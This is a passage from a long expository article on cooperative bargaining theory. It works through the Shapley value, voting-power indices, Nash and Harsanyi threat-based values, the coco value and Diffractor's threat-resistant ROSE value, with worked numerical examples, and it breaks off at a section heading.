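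This result does not need all of Shapley's axioms. *Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) points out that two requirements settle the division in a two-player constant-sum game: the shares must add up to the total, and nobody may get less than they can guarantee alone. Ann and Ben disagree completely about who should have the money, but both can work out 60 and 40 from the table.

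### Three players and one prize

Ann and Ben have nothing to gain from cooperating. But when three players compete for a fixed total, two of them can gain by cooperating against the third. Von Neumann and Morgenstern analysed a game in which each of three players secretly names one of the others. In a version with a prize of 90, two players who name each other take 45 each and the third gets nothing. If no two players name each other, everyone gets 30.

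X alone can guarantee nothing, because Y and Z can agree to name each other. X and Y together can guarantee 90 by naming each other. So each player alone is worth 0, each pair is worth 90, and all three together are worth 90. In every order, the second player to arrive adds 90 and the others add nothing, so each player's Shapley value is 30.

Any division of the 90 leaves some pair able to do better, so no division is stable, and the equal split does not predict how the game will end. If a pair forms, the third player may get nothing. But 30 is each player's average payoff if the three pairs are equally likely to form and each splits the prize evenly, because a player then gets 45 two times in three and nothing otherwise.

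The minmax theorem also implies that, in a constant-sum game with any number of players, the worth of a coalition and the worth of everyone outside it add up to v(N). If player i has yet to choose a side and the others have split into S and T, it follows that

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T).

Player i therefore adds the same amount to S as to T, even though the two coalitions have opposite goals.

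### Votes as worths

*A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (Shapley and Shubik, 1954) applies the Shapley value to voting. A coalition has a worth of 1 if it has enough votes to pass a motion and 0 otherwise. If voters join one at a time, exactly one of them, called the pivotal voter, turns a losing coalition into a winning one. A voter's Shapley–Shubik index is the share of all possible joining orders in which that voter is pivotal.

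Suppose that three shareholders hold 50, 49 and 1 votes, and that a motion needs 51.

| Order of arrival | Votes after each arrival | Pivotal shareholder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50, 49, 1 | 50, 99, 100 | 49 |
| 50, 1, 49 | 50, 51, 100 | 1 |
| 49, 50, 1 | 49, 99, 100 | 50 |
| 49, 1, 50 | 49, 50, 100 | 50 |
| 1, 50, 49 | 1, 51, 100 | 50 |
| 1, 49, 50 | 1, 50, 100 | 50 |

The indices are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The shareholder with 49 votes has no more power than the one with a single vote, because either can give the largest shareholder a majority and the two together cannot pass a motion without the largest shareholder. If the largest shareholder sold one vote to the smallest, the holdings would be 49, 49 and 2. Any two shareholders could then pass a motion, so each would have an index of 1/3, half of what the largest shareholder had before the sale.

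With holdings of 49, 49 and 2, one side wins every contested vote, so the game is constant-sum. With 50, 49 and 1 it is not quite constant-sum, because the largest shareholder can tie with the other two, and then neither side can pass anything. The Shapley value still applies, and it measures the power to block as well as the power to pass. Shapley and Shubik found that each voter has the same chance of casting the decisive vote whether voters join one at a time to pass a motion or to defeat it, because whoever is pivotal for passing it in one order is pivotal for blocking it in the reverse order. Supporters and opponents of a motion will therefore calculate the same indices.

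### The Security Council and Congress

In 1954 the United Nations Security Council had eleven members. A substantive resolution needed seven votes, including those of all five permanent members, who each had a veto. Shapley and Shubik calculated that the permanent members together had 98.7% of the power and the six elected members had 1.3%, so each permanent member had more than ninety times the power of an elected one.

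An elected member is pivotal only if it arrives seventh, after all five permanent members and exactly one of the other five elected members. That happens in 5 × 6! × 4! of the 11! orders, or about 0.22%, so the six elected members together have the 1.3%. In 1965 the Council grew to fifteen members, with ten elected seats and a threshold of nine votes. The same method gives the permanent members of this larger Council about 98.1% of the power and the elected members about 1.9%. Each elected member now has slightly less power, about 0.19%, because more of them share the total. These figures are approximate because the calculation treats every vote as a yes or a no, while a permanent member can abstain without vetoing a resolution.

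Shapley and Shubik found that a US representative, a senator and the president have power over legislation in the proportions 2:9:350. For the House, the Senate and the presidency, each taken as a whole, the proportions are about 5:5:2. These figures account for the power of two-thirds of both houses to override a presidential veto. Without that rule, the proportions for the three institutions would be about 1:1:2, so the override cuts the president's share from about a half to about a sixth.

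### Power before anyone's preferences are known

The index gives every order the same weight, although the voters' opinions make some coalitions likely and others almost impossible. Suppose the shareholders with 50 and 49 votes are rivals who never vote together. A motion can then pass only if the largest and smallest shareholders agree, so they have half the power each and the holder of 49 has none. The smallest shareholder's power has tripled, although everyone has the same number of votes as before. The problem also arises in ordinary cases, since most legislatures have parties whose members tend to vote together.

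Shapley and Shubik offered the index as an "a priori evaluation of the division of power", partly to help design legislatures. People who write voting rules often do not know who will vote under them or what the votes will be about. They warned that a change in the rules can introduce a bias that nobody intended or suspected. An index that leaves out preferences is useful for finding such a bias, but a prediction of next week's vote should draw on whatever is known about the voters.

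The index is also hard to defend as a fair share of anything except power. If the three shareholders put up capital in proportion to their votes, the one who supplied 49% would hardly accept the same sixth of the profits as the one who supplied 1%. The index describes how much power people have under a voting rule, and the rule may itself be unfair. For example, the permanent members' combined index of 98.7% is a better argument for reforming the Security Council than for giving them 98.7% of some benefit.

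### When threats make no difference

Instead of using guaranteed worth, one can assign each coalition in a strategic game its threat power, δ(S), which is the largest difference it can guarantee between its own total payoff and the outsiders' total. The Harsanyi–Shapley value is based on these differences. Kohlberg and Neyman prove (Proposition 3) that it equals the Shapley value based on guaranteed worth in constant-sum games and in pure-exchange economies, where people own goods and can only trade them.

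Their proof uses a single averaging formula that produces both values. For player i, the formula takes a number assigned to each coalition S, averages it over the coalitions of each size that contain i, and then averages the results over the sizes. The number is δ(S) for the Harsanyi–Shapley value and v(S) − v(N∖S) for the Shapley value based on guaranteed worth, where N∖S is everyone outside S. The two values are therefore equal if δ(S) = v(S) − v(N∖S) for every coalition.

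These two numbers can differ because v(S) − v(N∖S) is calculated by letting S use one plan to raise its own total and another to hold down the outsiders' total, while threat power requires S to do both with one plan. In a constant-sum game the two numbers are equal, because every unit that S gains is a unit that the outsiders lose, so the same plan is best for both purposes. Ann's threat power is 60 − 40 = 20. Averaging this with the 100 that she and Ben take together gives 60, the same as before.

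*Cooperative networks and Hodge-Shapley value* (2022) suggests a shorter derivation of the constant-sum result. It describes the Harsanyi–Shapley value as the ordinary Shapley value of a new game in which the worth of S is (v(N) − δ(N∖S))/2. Ben's threat power is −20, so Ann's worth in the new game is (100 + 20)/2 = 60, which is also her guaranteed worth. The new worths match the guaranteed worths in every constant-sum game, so both games give the same shares.

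In a pure-exchange economy, the reason is that a coalition cannot affect what outsiders achieve on their own. It can refuse to trade with them, but it cannot take or damage their goods. Suppose Carol owns a house worth 100,000 to her, and Dan would pay up to 160,000 for it. Leaving aside Dan's cash, Carol can guarantee 100,000, Dan can guarantee nothing, and together they can achieve 160,000. Carol's threat power is 100,000, and her share by either method is 130,000, the same as if she sold Dan the house for that price. The game is not constant-sum, because the sale creates 60,000 of value, but Carol and Dan still have opposed interests over the price.

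Kohlberg and Neyman note that the two values differ in exchange economies with taxes or voting. As Shapley warned, the worth a coalition can guarantee itself can be misleading in games that are not constant-sum and in which players can harm each other, because it ignores how much a threat would hurt the coalition that makes it.

### A common unit and enforceable agreements

Like Shapley's landlord and peasants, Ann and Ben have a common unit but no common goal, and their Shapley values are still well defined.

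Payoffs can be measured in something other than money. Kohlberg and Neyman suggest imagining a single prize that everyone wants and treating each player's probability of receiving it as their payoff. A player's value is then the probability, judged in advance, that a cooperative process would award them the prize. Three candidates for the same job have incompatible goals, but they could all measure their prospects this way.

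F and A, who disagreed about whether B's project did good or harm, had no such unit. If F would pay for the project to go ahead and A would pay to stop it, they could express each coalition's worth in money and apply the formula. The shares would then reflect how much each was willing to pay, and F and A could still disagree about how much good the project did.

Players also need enforceable agreements once coalitions matter. Ann can secure her 60 alone, but X and Y can secure 90 only if each can rely on the other to write down the right name. Von Neumann and Morgenstern discuss this need in their analysis of the three-player game, under the heading "Necessity of 'understandings'". Dividing the 90 unequally requires a further promise. If Z offers Y an extra 5 to abandon X, Y must trust Z to pay after the game, when Z no longer needs Y's help. Transferable utility assumes that Y and Z can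 divide the 90 however they like, which they cannot do unless someone can enforce that promise.

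## Threats and the Harsanyi–Shapley value

In most conflicts, the parties could gain by cooperating but can also hurt each other, often harming themselves in the process. In these games, which are neither constant-sum nor pure trade, the Shapley value based on guaranteed worth can be a very inaccurate measure of the strength of each party's position.

*Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) gives a simple case, retold here as a story about two neighbours. Ruth can be considerate or spiteful, and Colin has no choice to make. Ruth gets 2 either way, while Colin gets 2 if she is considerate and 0 if she is spiteful. Ruth can guarantee herself 2, Colin can guarantee himself nothing, and together they can get 4, so the Shapley value is 3 for Ruth and 1 for Colin.

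Now suppose that spite would cost Ruth a million. She can still guarantee herself 2 by being considerate, and Colin still can't guarantee himself anything, because she could be spiteful. The worths are unchanged, so the Shapley value still gives Ruth 3 and Colin 1, and Colin would be paying Ruth 1 to call off a threat that would ruin her if she carried it out.

The mistake is that Ruth's worth is calculated as if she were considerate and Colin's as if she were spiteful, and she can't be both. Shapley admitted in 1953, in a passage that Kohlberg and Neyman quote, that the characteristic function doesn't distinguish between "threats that damage just the threatened party and threats that damage both parties". He thought this criticism had little force in constant-sum games, where harming the other side is the same as helping oneself. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had raised a similar doubt about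 their own method, since in games that are not constant-sum a single change of plan can benefit both sides.

### Nash's variable threats

John Nash first studied bargaining in which the outcome of a breakdown is fixed in advance. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to players who choose what they will do to each other if talks fail. With transferable utility, the procedure has three steps.

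1. Each player declares a threat, which is a plan they commit themselves to carrying out if there is no agreement. The plan may involve chance.
2. The two threats together produce a payoff for each player, π₁ and π₂. This pair is the disagreement point.
3. The players agree on whichever actions give the largest total, s, and split the gain over the disagreement point equally.

The gain is s − π₁ − π₂, so player 1 ends up with

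π₁ + ½(s − π₁ − π₂) = ½s + ½(π₁ − π₂)

and player 2 ends up with ½s − ½(π₁ − π₂). The total s does not depend on the threats, so the only thing about them that matters is the difference π₁ − π₂. Player 1 wants this difference to be as large as possible and player 2 wants it to be as small as possible. Choosing threats is therefore a zero-sum game, even if the original game is not, and the minmax theorem gives it a definite value, δ. The final payoffs are

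s/2 + δ/2 for player 1 and s/2 − δ/2 for player 2.

In Ruth and Colin's game, the difference is 0 if Ruth is considerate. If she loses nothing by being spiteful, spite raises the difference to 2, so δ = 2, Ruth gets 3 and Colin gets 1. If she loses a million by it, her best "threat" is to be considerate, so δ = 0 and each gets 2. The payoffs change gradually between these cases, so if she loses 1, for instance, δ = 1 and she gets 2.5. If she loses 2 or more, the threat gains her nothing, because she loses at least as much as Colin does.

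### Making a threat more expensive

Kohlberg and Neyman make the same point with two games in which both players have choices. Ruth chooses the row, Colin chooses the column, and Ruth's payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up | 1, 5 | 2, 4 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The largest total payoff is 6. Ruth's payoff minus Colin's is −4 or −2 if she plays Up and 0 if she plays Down. She therefore threatens Down, which makes δ = 0, and each player gets 3. They could reach this division by playing Up and Left, with Colin giving Ruth 2 of his 5.

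The other game differs only in that Ruth gets −1 instead of 0 when she plays Down and Colin plays Left. Down is still her best threat, but Colin can now answer it with Left, which makes her payoff minus his equal to −1. The disagreement point is −1 for Ruth and 0 for Colin. Moving from there to a total of 6 gains them 7, and splitting that gain equally leaves Ruth with 2.5 and Colin with 3.5.

| Ruth's payoff from Down and Left | δ | Division based on threats | Shapley value based on guaranteed worth |
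| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 3, 3 | 3.5, 2.5 |
| −1 | −1 | 2.5, 3.5 | 3.5, 2.5 |

Both games have the same Shapley value because they have the same guaranteed worths. Ruth can secure 1 by playing Up and can hold Colin to 0 by playing Down.

Nash's procedure lets Ruth commit herself to Down before the talks begin, so Colin can't ignore her threat. Without that commitment, one could argue that Colin shouldn't pay anything. If the players can't make agreements, Ruth does better with Up whatever Colin does, so he could play Left and collect 5.

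Kalai and Kalai defend this assumption with a story about two neighbours who share a lawn. Watering it is worth 1 to the neighbour who does the work and 5 to the other. If either can do it, equal shares of 3 seem reasonable. If Colin's sprinkler breaks, only Ruth can water. But if Colin could then insist on his 5, each neighbour would have a reason to break their own sprinkler first. And if Colin can walk away from the talks, Ruth can too, after irrevocably ordering her gardener to water only if Colin pays her 4. Each can imagine a commitment that leaves them with 5 and the other with 1. Nash's method treats the two players as equally able to commit, which is a reasonable default but a poor assumption when only one of them can make a binding commitment.

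### The coco value

Kalai and Kalai get the same two-player division by splitting each game into a cooperative part and a competitive part. For any outcome, each player's payoff is the average of the two payoffs, plus or minus half the difference between them. The averages form a team game, in which both players want the same thing, and the half-differences form a zero-sum game. Each player's cooperative-competitive value, or coco value, is the best payoff in the team game, s/2, plus that player's minmax value in the zero-sum game, which is δ/2 for one player and −δ/2 for the other.

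In their example, two hot-dog sellers each choose between the airport, where customers want 40 hot dogs a day, and the beach, where they want 100. If both choose the same place, they split its customers. The first seller makes $1 per hot dog and the second makes $2.

| | Second at the airport | Second at the beach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First at the airport | 20, 40 | 40, 200 |
| First at the beach | 100, 80 | 50, 100 |

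The sellers earn the most together, $240 a day, when the second is at the beach and the first is at the airport. An equal split would give each $120. In the competitive part, both go to the beach, where the second seller earns $50 more than the first, so half of that difference, $25, moves from the first seller's share to the second's. The coco value is therefore $95 for the first seller and $145 for the second. To reach this division, the second seller pays the first $55 a day to stay at the airport.

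The Shapley value based on guaranteed worth is also 95 and 145. Going to the beach is each seller's best way both to protect his own earnings and to hold down his rival's, so neither needs a separate plan for each aim. The flaw in guaranteed worth doesn't appear in every game where players can harm each other.

The published version, Kalai and Kalai (2013), notes that the solutions Nash, John Harsanyi, Howard Raiffa and Reinhard Selten had proposed separately coincide for two players with transferable utility and full information. Kalai and Kalai added a direct formula, a set of axioms and an extension to players with private information. In one variant, the beach has 200 customers if it is sunny and none if it is cloudy, with equal chances. If neither seller knows the weather in advance, the values are still 95 and 145. If only the first seller knows, they are 115 and 145. If only the second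 knows, they are 85 and 175. The forecast adds 20 to the total in either case, but the second seller gains 30 from having it because it also makes him a more dangerous competitor.

### More than two players

Harsanyi extended Nash's idea to any number of players in 1963. His procedure is complicated, but its main ingredient is each coalition's threat power, the largest difference between its own total payoff and the outsiders' total that it can guarantee:

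δ(S) = max over x of [ min over y of ( Σ gᵢ(x, y) for i in S − Σ gⱼ(x, y) for j outside S ) ]

where x is a joint plan for S, y is a joint plan for the outsiders, and the g's are the players' payoffs. The threat power of the grand coalition, δ(N), is the largest total available, since it has no outsiders. By the minmax theorem, the threat power of the outsiders is always −δ(S).

Kohlberg and Neyman's averaging formula replaces Harsanyi's procedure. If δᵢ,ₖ is the average threat power of the k-member coalitions that include player i, then player i's value is

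γᵢ = (δᵢ,₁ + δᵢ,₂ + … + δᵢ,ₙ) / n.

With two players, the value is ½δ + ½s, as in Nash's solution. Like the Shapley value, it can also be calculated by having the players arrive in random order. Player i's value is then the average threat power of the coalition made up of i and everyone who arrived before i.

The threat powers are not quite a characteristic function, because the empty coalition has a threat power of −δ(N) instead of 0. However, Kohlberg and Neyman (2018) show in *Games of Threats* that close analogues of Shapley's axioms still single out one rule for functions of this kind. On average, a player's marginal contribution to threat power is exactly twice the player's value.

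Their three-player example illustrates the formula. Player 1 chooses Up or Down, player 2 chooses Left or Right, and player 3 makes no choice. Each player gets 2 if the choices are Up and Left, 1 if they are Down and Right, and 0 otherwise.

If player 1 plays alone against the other two, Up and Left give player 1 a payoff of 2 and the others a total of 4, so player 1 has a deficit of 2. Down and Right give player 1 a deficit of 1, and the other two combinations give both sides equal payoffs. Player 1 therefore tries to avoid the first two outcomes, and does best by playing Up with probability ⅓, which keeps the average deficit at ⅔ whatever player 2 does.

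| Size of coalition | Threat power of coalitions containing player 1 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | {1}: −⅔ | −⅔ |
| 2 | {1, 2}: 2; {1, 3}: ⅔ | 4/3 |
| 3 | {1, 2, 3}: 6 | 6 |

Player 1 gets the average of −⅔, 4/3 and 6, which is 20/9, or about 2.22. Player 2 is in the same position and gets the same amount. That leaves 14/9, or about 1.56, for player 3, who gives 2/9 to each of the others so that they won't play Down and Right.

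Every outcome in this game gives all three players the same payoff, so they agree about which outcome is best. Player 3 still has to give the others part of its payoff, because they can threaten to spoil the outcome for everyone. Guaranteed worth makes player 3's position look much weaker, because it doesn't count what players 1 and 2 would lose by carrying out their threat. The Shapley value based on guaranteed worth is about 2.56 for each of players 1 and 2 and 0.89 for player 3.

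### The axiom of balanced threats

Harsanyi's modification was at first no better justified than the method it replaced. Shapley's uniqueness theorem takes each coalition's worth as given, so it can't determine whether that worth should reflect the harm a coalition would suffer by carrying out its own threats. Kohlberg and Neyman avoid this problem by applying their axioms directly to the strategic game.

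Four of the five axioms are Shapley's efficiency, symmetry, null-player and additivity, restated for actions and payoffs. Symmetry now applies to two players whose payoffs are always identical and who could swap actions without changing anyone's payoff. A null player is one whose own payoff is always zero and whose actions never affect anybody. Additivity applies to players who play two unrelated games at once. The fifth axiom, balanced threats, is new and requires that everyone get zero if every coalition, including the grand coalition, has a threat power of zero.

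The Harsanyi–Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all five axioms. It also gives every player at least as much as they could guarantee alone, although this is not an axiom.

The balanced-threats axiom applies directly only to games in which there is nothing to share and no coalition can guarantee itself an advantage over the rest. It still determines the players' shares in all other games, because one can always add a second game that cancels the threats in the first. Suppose, for example, that two players each get 1 if both consent to a project and nothing otherwise. Neither has any threat power alone, and together they have a threat power of 2. In the cancelling game, each player must name at least one of the two players, possibly themselves, and a player loses 1 each time somebody names them. If they play against each other, each names the other and both lose 1, so neither has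 an advantage. Even if they cooperate, they lose at least 2 in total. When they play both games at once, every threat power is zero, so the axiom gives both players zero. By additivity, each player's share in one game must be the negative of their share in the other.

Kohlberg and Neyman use the same technique to show that two games with the same threat powers must have the same values. They then combine consent games and cancelling games, whose values the axioms already fix, into a game with any given list of threat powers.

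The choice between the Harsanyi–Shapley value and the Shapley value based on guaranteed worth depends on one axiom. The Shapley value based on guaranteed worth satisfies the first four axioms but not balanced threats. It is the only rule that satisfies those four and a different fifth axiom, under which everyone gets zero if each coalition can guarantee exactly as much as its outsiders can.

To test it, we can take the version of Ruth and Colin's game in which Ruth loses a million by being spiteful, and subtract 2 from every payoff. If Ruth is considerate, both get 0, which is the best they can do. If she is spiteful, Colin loses 2 and she loses a million. Neither pays the other anything under balanced threats, but Colin pays Ruth 1 under guaranteed worth. Balanced threats is clearly the better axiom here. This is more debatable when spite hurts Ruth only slightly more than it hurts Colin,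 since people do sometimes accept a loss of 3 to make an enemy lose 2.

Threat power also relies more heavily on a common unit than guaranteed worth does. Both measures add up the payoffs of a coalition's members, but threat power then subtracts the payoffs of its opponents, which makes sense only if a unit lost on one side offsets a unit lost on the other.

### Two firms in one market

Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of 1 − q₁ − q₂, where q₁ and q₂ are the quantities they produce. Firm 1 produces at no cost, and firm 2 produces at a cost of 0.5 per unit. If they form a cartel, firm 1 should produce everything. It makes 0.5 units and sells them at a price of 0.5, for a profit of 0.25. How should the two firms divide this profit?

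Either firm can flood the market and leave the other with nothing, so neither can guarantee itself a profit. The Shapley value therefore gives each firm 0.125, which Kohlberg and Neyman call "nonsensical", because the more efficient firm surely has the stronger position. Firm 2 would have to produce a whole unit to drive the price to zero, which would cost it 0.5, twice the profit at stake. Firm 1 only has to produce its usual 0.5 units, since the price is then no higher than firm 2's costs.

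To find the Harsanyi–Shapley value, write out the difference between the two profits:

(1 − q₁ − q₂)q₁ − (1 − q₁ − q₂ − 0.5)q₂ = q₁(1 − q₁) − q₂(0.5 − q₂)

The terms in which the two quantities multiply each other cancel, so each firm can choose its threat without considering the other's. Firm 1 makes its term as large as possible, which is 0.25, by producing 0.5. Firm 2 makes its own term as large as possible, which is 0.0625, by producing 0.25. These are the profits that each firm would make as a monopolist. So δ = 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875, and with s = 0.25 the payoffs are

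0.125 + 0.09375 = 0.21875 for firm 1 and 0.125 − 0.09375 = 0.03125 for firm 2.

Firm 2 contributes nothing to the cartel. If the firms competed, firm 1 would still produce 0.5 and make the full 0.25, while firm 2 would stay idle. Firm 1 pays 0.03125 so that firm 2 won't carry out its threat. If firm 2 did carry it out, firm 1 would lose 0.125 and firm 2 would lose 0.0625. The payment is half the difference between these two losses.

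Kohlberg and Neyman find that when there are more firms, all of them share equally what the least efficient would earn as a monopolist. All but the least efficient then share the additional amount that the second least efficient would earn as a monopolist, and so on, until the most efficient firm alone takes the last increment.

### The official who can block everything

Kohlberg and Neyman also apply the value to corruption. An official must approve or reject a set of projects as a whole, such as converting offices to flats throughout a neighbourhood. Each of n developers gains 1 if the official approves and nothing otherwise, and the official's payoff is always zero. If n is large, the official's value is about a quarter of the total gain, and each developer keeps about three-quarters of their gain.

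The quarter comes from averaging the official's threat power over coalitions with different numbers of developers. Suppose j of the n developers side with the official. If the official rejects everything, both sides get zero. If the official approves, the official's side gets j and the other side gets n − j, a difference of 2j − n. With fewer than half the developers, the official's side does better by rejecting, so its threat power is 0. With more than half, it does better by approving, and its threat power rises steadily to n. The average over all values of j is close to n/4. With ten developers, the official gets 30/11 out of 10, or about 27%.

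Guaranteed worth would give the official half, but it assumes that the official can approve allies' projects while rejecting outsiders', which a blanket decision does not allow. If the official could decide project by project, half would be correct, because each project would be a separate negotiation. An official with only one licence to give to n equally profitable applicants gets more: n/(n + 1) of the licence's value, or 90% with nine applicants.

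The officials' share depends heavily on how the power to approve is divided. If two officials must both approve, together they get 5/12 of the total, about 42%. If either can approve alone, they get only about 8% between them, because a developer whom one official turns away can go to the other.

Kohlberg and Neyman read the official's value as a measure of how much he could make from bribes, which would help in designing penalties. In an earlier working paper, they calculate the effect of a penalty for blocking projects without good reason. If the expected penalty is a fraction c of the output that the official destroys, his value is multiplied by (1 − c)². A penalty of half the lost output therefore cuts his share from 25% to about 6%. Under guaranteed worth, the penalty would have no effect, because the official could still hold the developers to zero.

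These percentages depend on enforceable agreements, which are least plausible in these cases. No court will order a developer to pay a bribe he has promised, or a cartel to share its profits. The comparisons between rules seem more trustworthy than the percentages, since they depend less on every deal going through. For instance, letting either of two officials approve a project leaves much less room for extortion than requiring both to sign.

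### Bargaining power is not entitlement

The Harsanyi–Shapley value estimates what people could get by bargaining if they can commit to threats and enforce deals. It can therefore assign a corrupt official a quarter of a neighbourhood's profits, even though the official doesn't deserve them.

The Harsanyi–Shapley value has some experimental support as an estimate of bargaining outcomes. Sakurai (1990), in *Modeling Strategic Threats*, compared von Neumann and Morgenstern's characteristic function with Harsanyi's and found that Harsanyi's described the results of an experiment significantly more accurately. This is evidence that real bargainers consider how much a threat would hurt the party making it. It doesn't show that they agree on the exact division the value gives, and Kalai and Kalai don't claim that the coco value describes behaviour.

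Kalai and Kalai recommend the coco value to arbitrators as a fair outcome, and part of its appeal is the equal split in Nash's third step. But the threats don't determine that split. Suppose Ruth can give both herself and Colin 1, or leave both with nothing. The coco value is 1 each, but Kalai and Kalai point out that an arbitrator could weight the players unequally and arrive at any division from 1 each to 2 for Ruth and 0 for Colin. They can imagine real situations that would support different divisions.

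They also limit their own argument about the lawn. If the neighbours own it jointly, Colin should arguably pay Ruth 2 to water it. But suppose Ruth owns it alone and Colin merely enjoys the view. Watering is still worth 1 to her and 5 to him, and her threat not to water is just as effective, yet it may seem unfair for her to charge him for watering her own grass. The payoffs are the same in both cases, so any rule based on payoffs alone must give the same answer. An argument that this answer is fair would have to start from something else, such as who owns the lawn.

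## Allocation rules that do not reward threats

Under the Harsanyi–Shapley value, a player who acquires a way to hurt the others at little loss to itself gets a larger share. That may describe how hard bargainers behave, but a group that adopted it as a rule would give all its members a reason to look for new ways to harm one another. Diffractor (2022), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, raised this problem in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, imagining a player who gains an option that costs nothing to use and that the other player would pay $1,000 to avoid. Under the coco value, the threatening player can demand $500 for not using the option.

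### What the ability to harm is worth

Suppose that Bob has three actions, and that Alice can do nothing except pay him. All payoffs are in money.

| Bob's action | Alice | Bob | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Help Alice | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| Do what he likes best | 30 | 41 | 71 |
| Harm Alice | −200 | 0 | −200 |

Helping produces the largest total, so every rule in this section has Bob help. The rules differ only over what Alice pays him.

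Bob's strongest threat is to harm Alice, which would leave him 200 ahead of her. The coco value gives him half of the best total plus half of that lead, or 60 + 100 = 160, and gives Alice −40. Since Bob gets 20 from helping, Alice has to pay him another 140 for help that is worth 100 to her. She would do better if Bob ignored her and did what he likes best, which would leave her with 30.

Without the harmful action, Bob's largest possible lead is 41 − 30 = 11 and his coco value falls to 65.5. Being able to harm Alice is therefore worth 94.5 to him, although he never does it. Each extra unit of harm he could do would raise his coco value by half a unit, so he would get 260 if he could do 400 units of harm instead of 200.

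The Shapley value based on guaranteed worth gives Bob even more. Alone, Bob can secure 41 and Alice only −200, so Bob gets 180.5, the average of 41 and 120 − (−200) = 320. This exceeds 160 because guaranteed worth doesn't include the 41 that Bob would give up by carrying out his threat. Without the harmful action, this method also gives him 65.5.

### Can an extra option make a player worse off?

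Kalai and Kalai derived the coco value from a set of axioms, so any rule that gives a different answer must break at least one of them. Diffractor blames the axiom that gaining an action never lowers a player's share.

Suppose Bob's only action is to harm Alice, but Alice has a button that gives her −40 and Bob 160. Bob ends up 200 ahead whether or not she presses it, so the other axioms also put him 200 ahead in the division, and he gets 160. Now give Bob his other two actions. If gaining actions never lowers a share, he still gets at least 160. Finally, take away Alice's button, which restores the original game. Losing an action can't raise her share, so Bob still gets at least 160.

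The doubtful step is the one where Bob gains his other actions. Alice might well pay a large sum to someone who, without the payment, couldn't avoid doing her 200 of damage. It doesn't follow that she should pay as much to someone who could choose to do something else.

Diffractor argues against the axiom with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each can swerve or keep going. Suppose each driver gets 3 if both swerve and loses 10 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. When one car has no steering wheel, any sensible opponent will swerve, so the driver who can't steer gets 5. Adding a steering wheel gives that driver the option to swerve, but the opponent can then ask for equal treatment, which leaves the driver with 3 instead of 5.

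The coco value satisfies the axiom here because it gives the driver 3 in both cases. Under this value, the opponent can threaten to crash into a car that cannot turn.

### A fallback that nobody would regret

In Nash's procedure, players choose threats for their effect on the talks. Bob doesn't want to harm Alice, and plans to do so only because he expects her to give in. Diffractor's first repair keeps the equal split of the gain but requires each player's fallback to be a best response to the other's, so that each would still want to carry it out if the talks failed.

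Alice has no choice to make, so Bob's best response is to do what he likes best. The disagreement point is then 30 for Alice and 41 for Bob. Helping adds 49 to the total, and Bob's half of that gain brings him to 65.5, whether or not the harmful action is available to him.

The fallback could be a Nash equilibrium, but Diffractor prefers a correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, players may base their actions on a shared random signal, as drivers do at a traffic light, and no player gains by ignoring the signal. Correlated equilibria are easier to compute than Nash equilibria, and any lottery over them is also a correlated equilibrium.

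Many games have several equilibria, however, and the choice of which one to use as the fallback can determine the whole division. Chicken has one equilibrium in which the other driver swerves and one in which you do. Each produces the largest possible total, 6, so there is no gain left to split, and you get 5 or 1 depending on which equilibrium is the fallback. Tossing a coin between the two would give each driver 3 on average, but a game with less symmetry has no equally obvious choice.

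With more than two players, a coalition's worth is also unclear. Averaging marginal contributions requires knowing what each coalition S would get in equilibrium against the other players. Those players might act as one team or separately, and each assumption can produce several equilibria.

In a later post, Diffractor noted another flaw: tiny changes in preferences can change the division enormously. Suppose Bob comes to enjoy harming Alice. If harming her is worth 40.99 to him, his fallback is still his favourite pastime and he gets 65.5. If it is worth 41.01, his fallback is to harm her and he gets about 180.5. A commenter on the earlier post had warned that equilibrium fallbacks would give players like Bob an extra reason to change their preferences before the talks.

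### Paying Bob just enough

The later post proposed the ROSE value, which starts from the case in which one player acts and the other can only pay. Alice pays Bob just enough to make helping as good for him as his favourite action. Bob ends up with 41 and Alice keeps the rest:

- Bob gets the most he could get without any payment, which is 41.
- Alice gets the best total minus that amount, 120 − 41 = 79.

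Since helping is worth 20 to Bob, Alice pays him 21, plus a cent if he needs a reason to prefer helping. His power to harm her doesn't affect the amount, because he wouldn't harm her for its own sake.

| Rule | Bob's share if he can harm Alice | Bob's share if he can't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley value based on guaranteed worth | 180.5 | 65.5 |
| Coco value | 160 | 65.5 |
| Equal split from an equilibrium fallback | 65.5 | 65.5 |
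| ROSE value | 41 | 41 |

Diffractor shows that, in games where Alice can only pay, this is the only division that satisfies five conditions:

- Nobody gets less than they can guarantee alone.
- An action that merely duplicates what a player can already do changes nothing.
- The shares add up to the best available total.
- Bob's share never falls when he gains an action.
- Nothing changes if players gain buttons that destroy payoffs, their own or other people's, at no cost to whoever presses them.

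The last condition is threat resistance. If Bob brings a gun to the talks but has no wish to fire it, Alice should pay him the same amount as if he had not brought it. Otherwise, he has a reason to bring one.

The proof builds up Bob's actions in stages.

1. Give Bob only two actions: helping, and a special button that gives Alice 79 and himself 41. Alice is sure of at least 79, Bob can guarantee 41, and the best total is 120, so the shares must be exactly 79 and 41.
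2. Add buttons that destroy payoffs. By threat resistance, the shares stay the same.
3. Add Bob's favourite action and the harmful one. He could already produce the same payoffs by pressing the special button and then destroying 49 of Alice's payoff, or 279 of hers and 41 of his own. The new actions are duplicates, so again nothing changes.
4. Take away the special button and the destructive ones. Losing actions can't raise Bob's share above 41, but his favourite action still guarantees him 41. He therefore gets 41, and the game is back to the original.

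The coco value satisfies the first four conditions and fails only threat resistance. The equal split from an equilibrium fallback fails the condition that Bob never loses by gaining an action. If he discovered a pastime worth 42 to him and 77 to Alice, it would become his fallback. Helping would then add only 1 to their combined payoff, and his share would fall from 65.5 to 42.5.

The proof uses the same axiom that Diffractor rejects in general, which is a little awkward. It needs the axiom only for Bob, and only when Alice has no actions to respond with, so it doesn't conflict with the Chicken argument. Still, someone who thinks Bob deserves part of the 49 he creates by helping could reasonably give up the axiom instead.

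### When both players can act

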